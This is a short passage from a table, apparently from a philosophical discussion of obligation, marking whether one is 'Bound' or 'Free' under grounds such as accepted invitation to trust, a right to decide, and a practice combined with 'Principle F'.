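| Accepted invitation to trust | Bound | Free | Bound unless trust is hopeless | Bound | Free |
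| Right to decide | Bound | Free | Bound | Bound | Free |
| Practice together with Principle F | Bound, if the practice says so | Free | Bound, but not to him in particular | Bound | Free |
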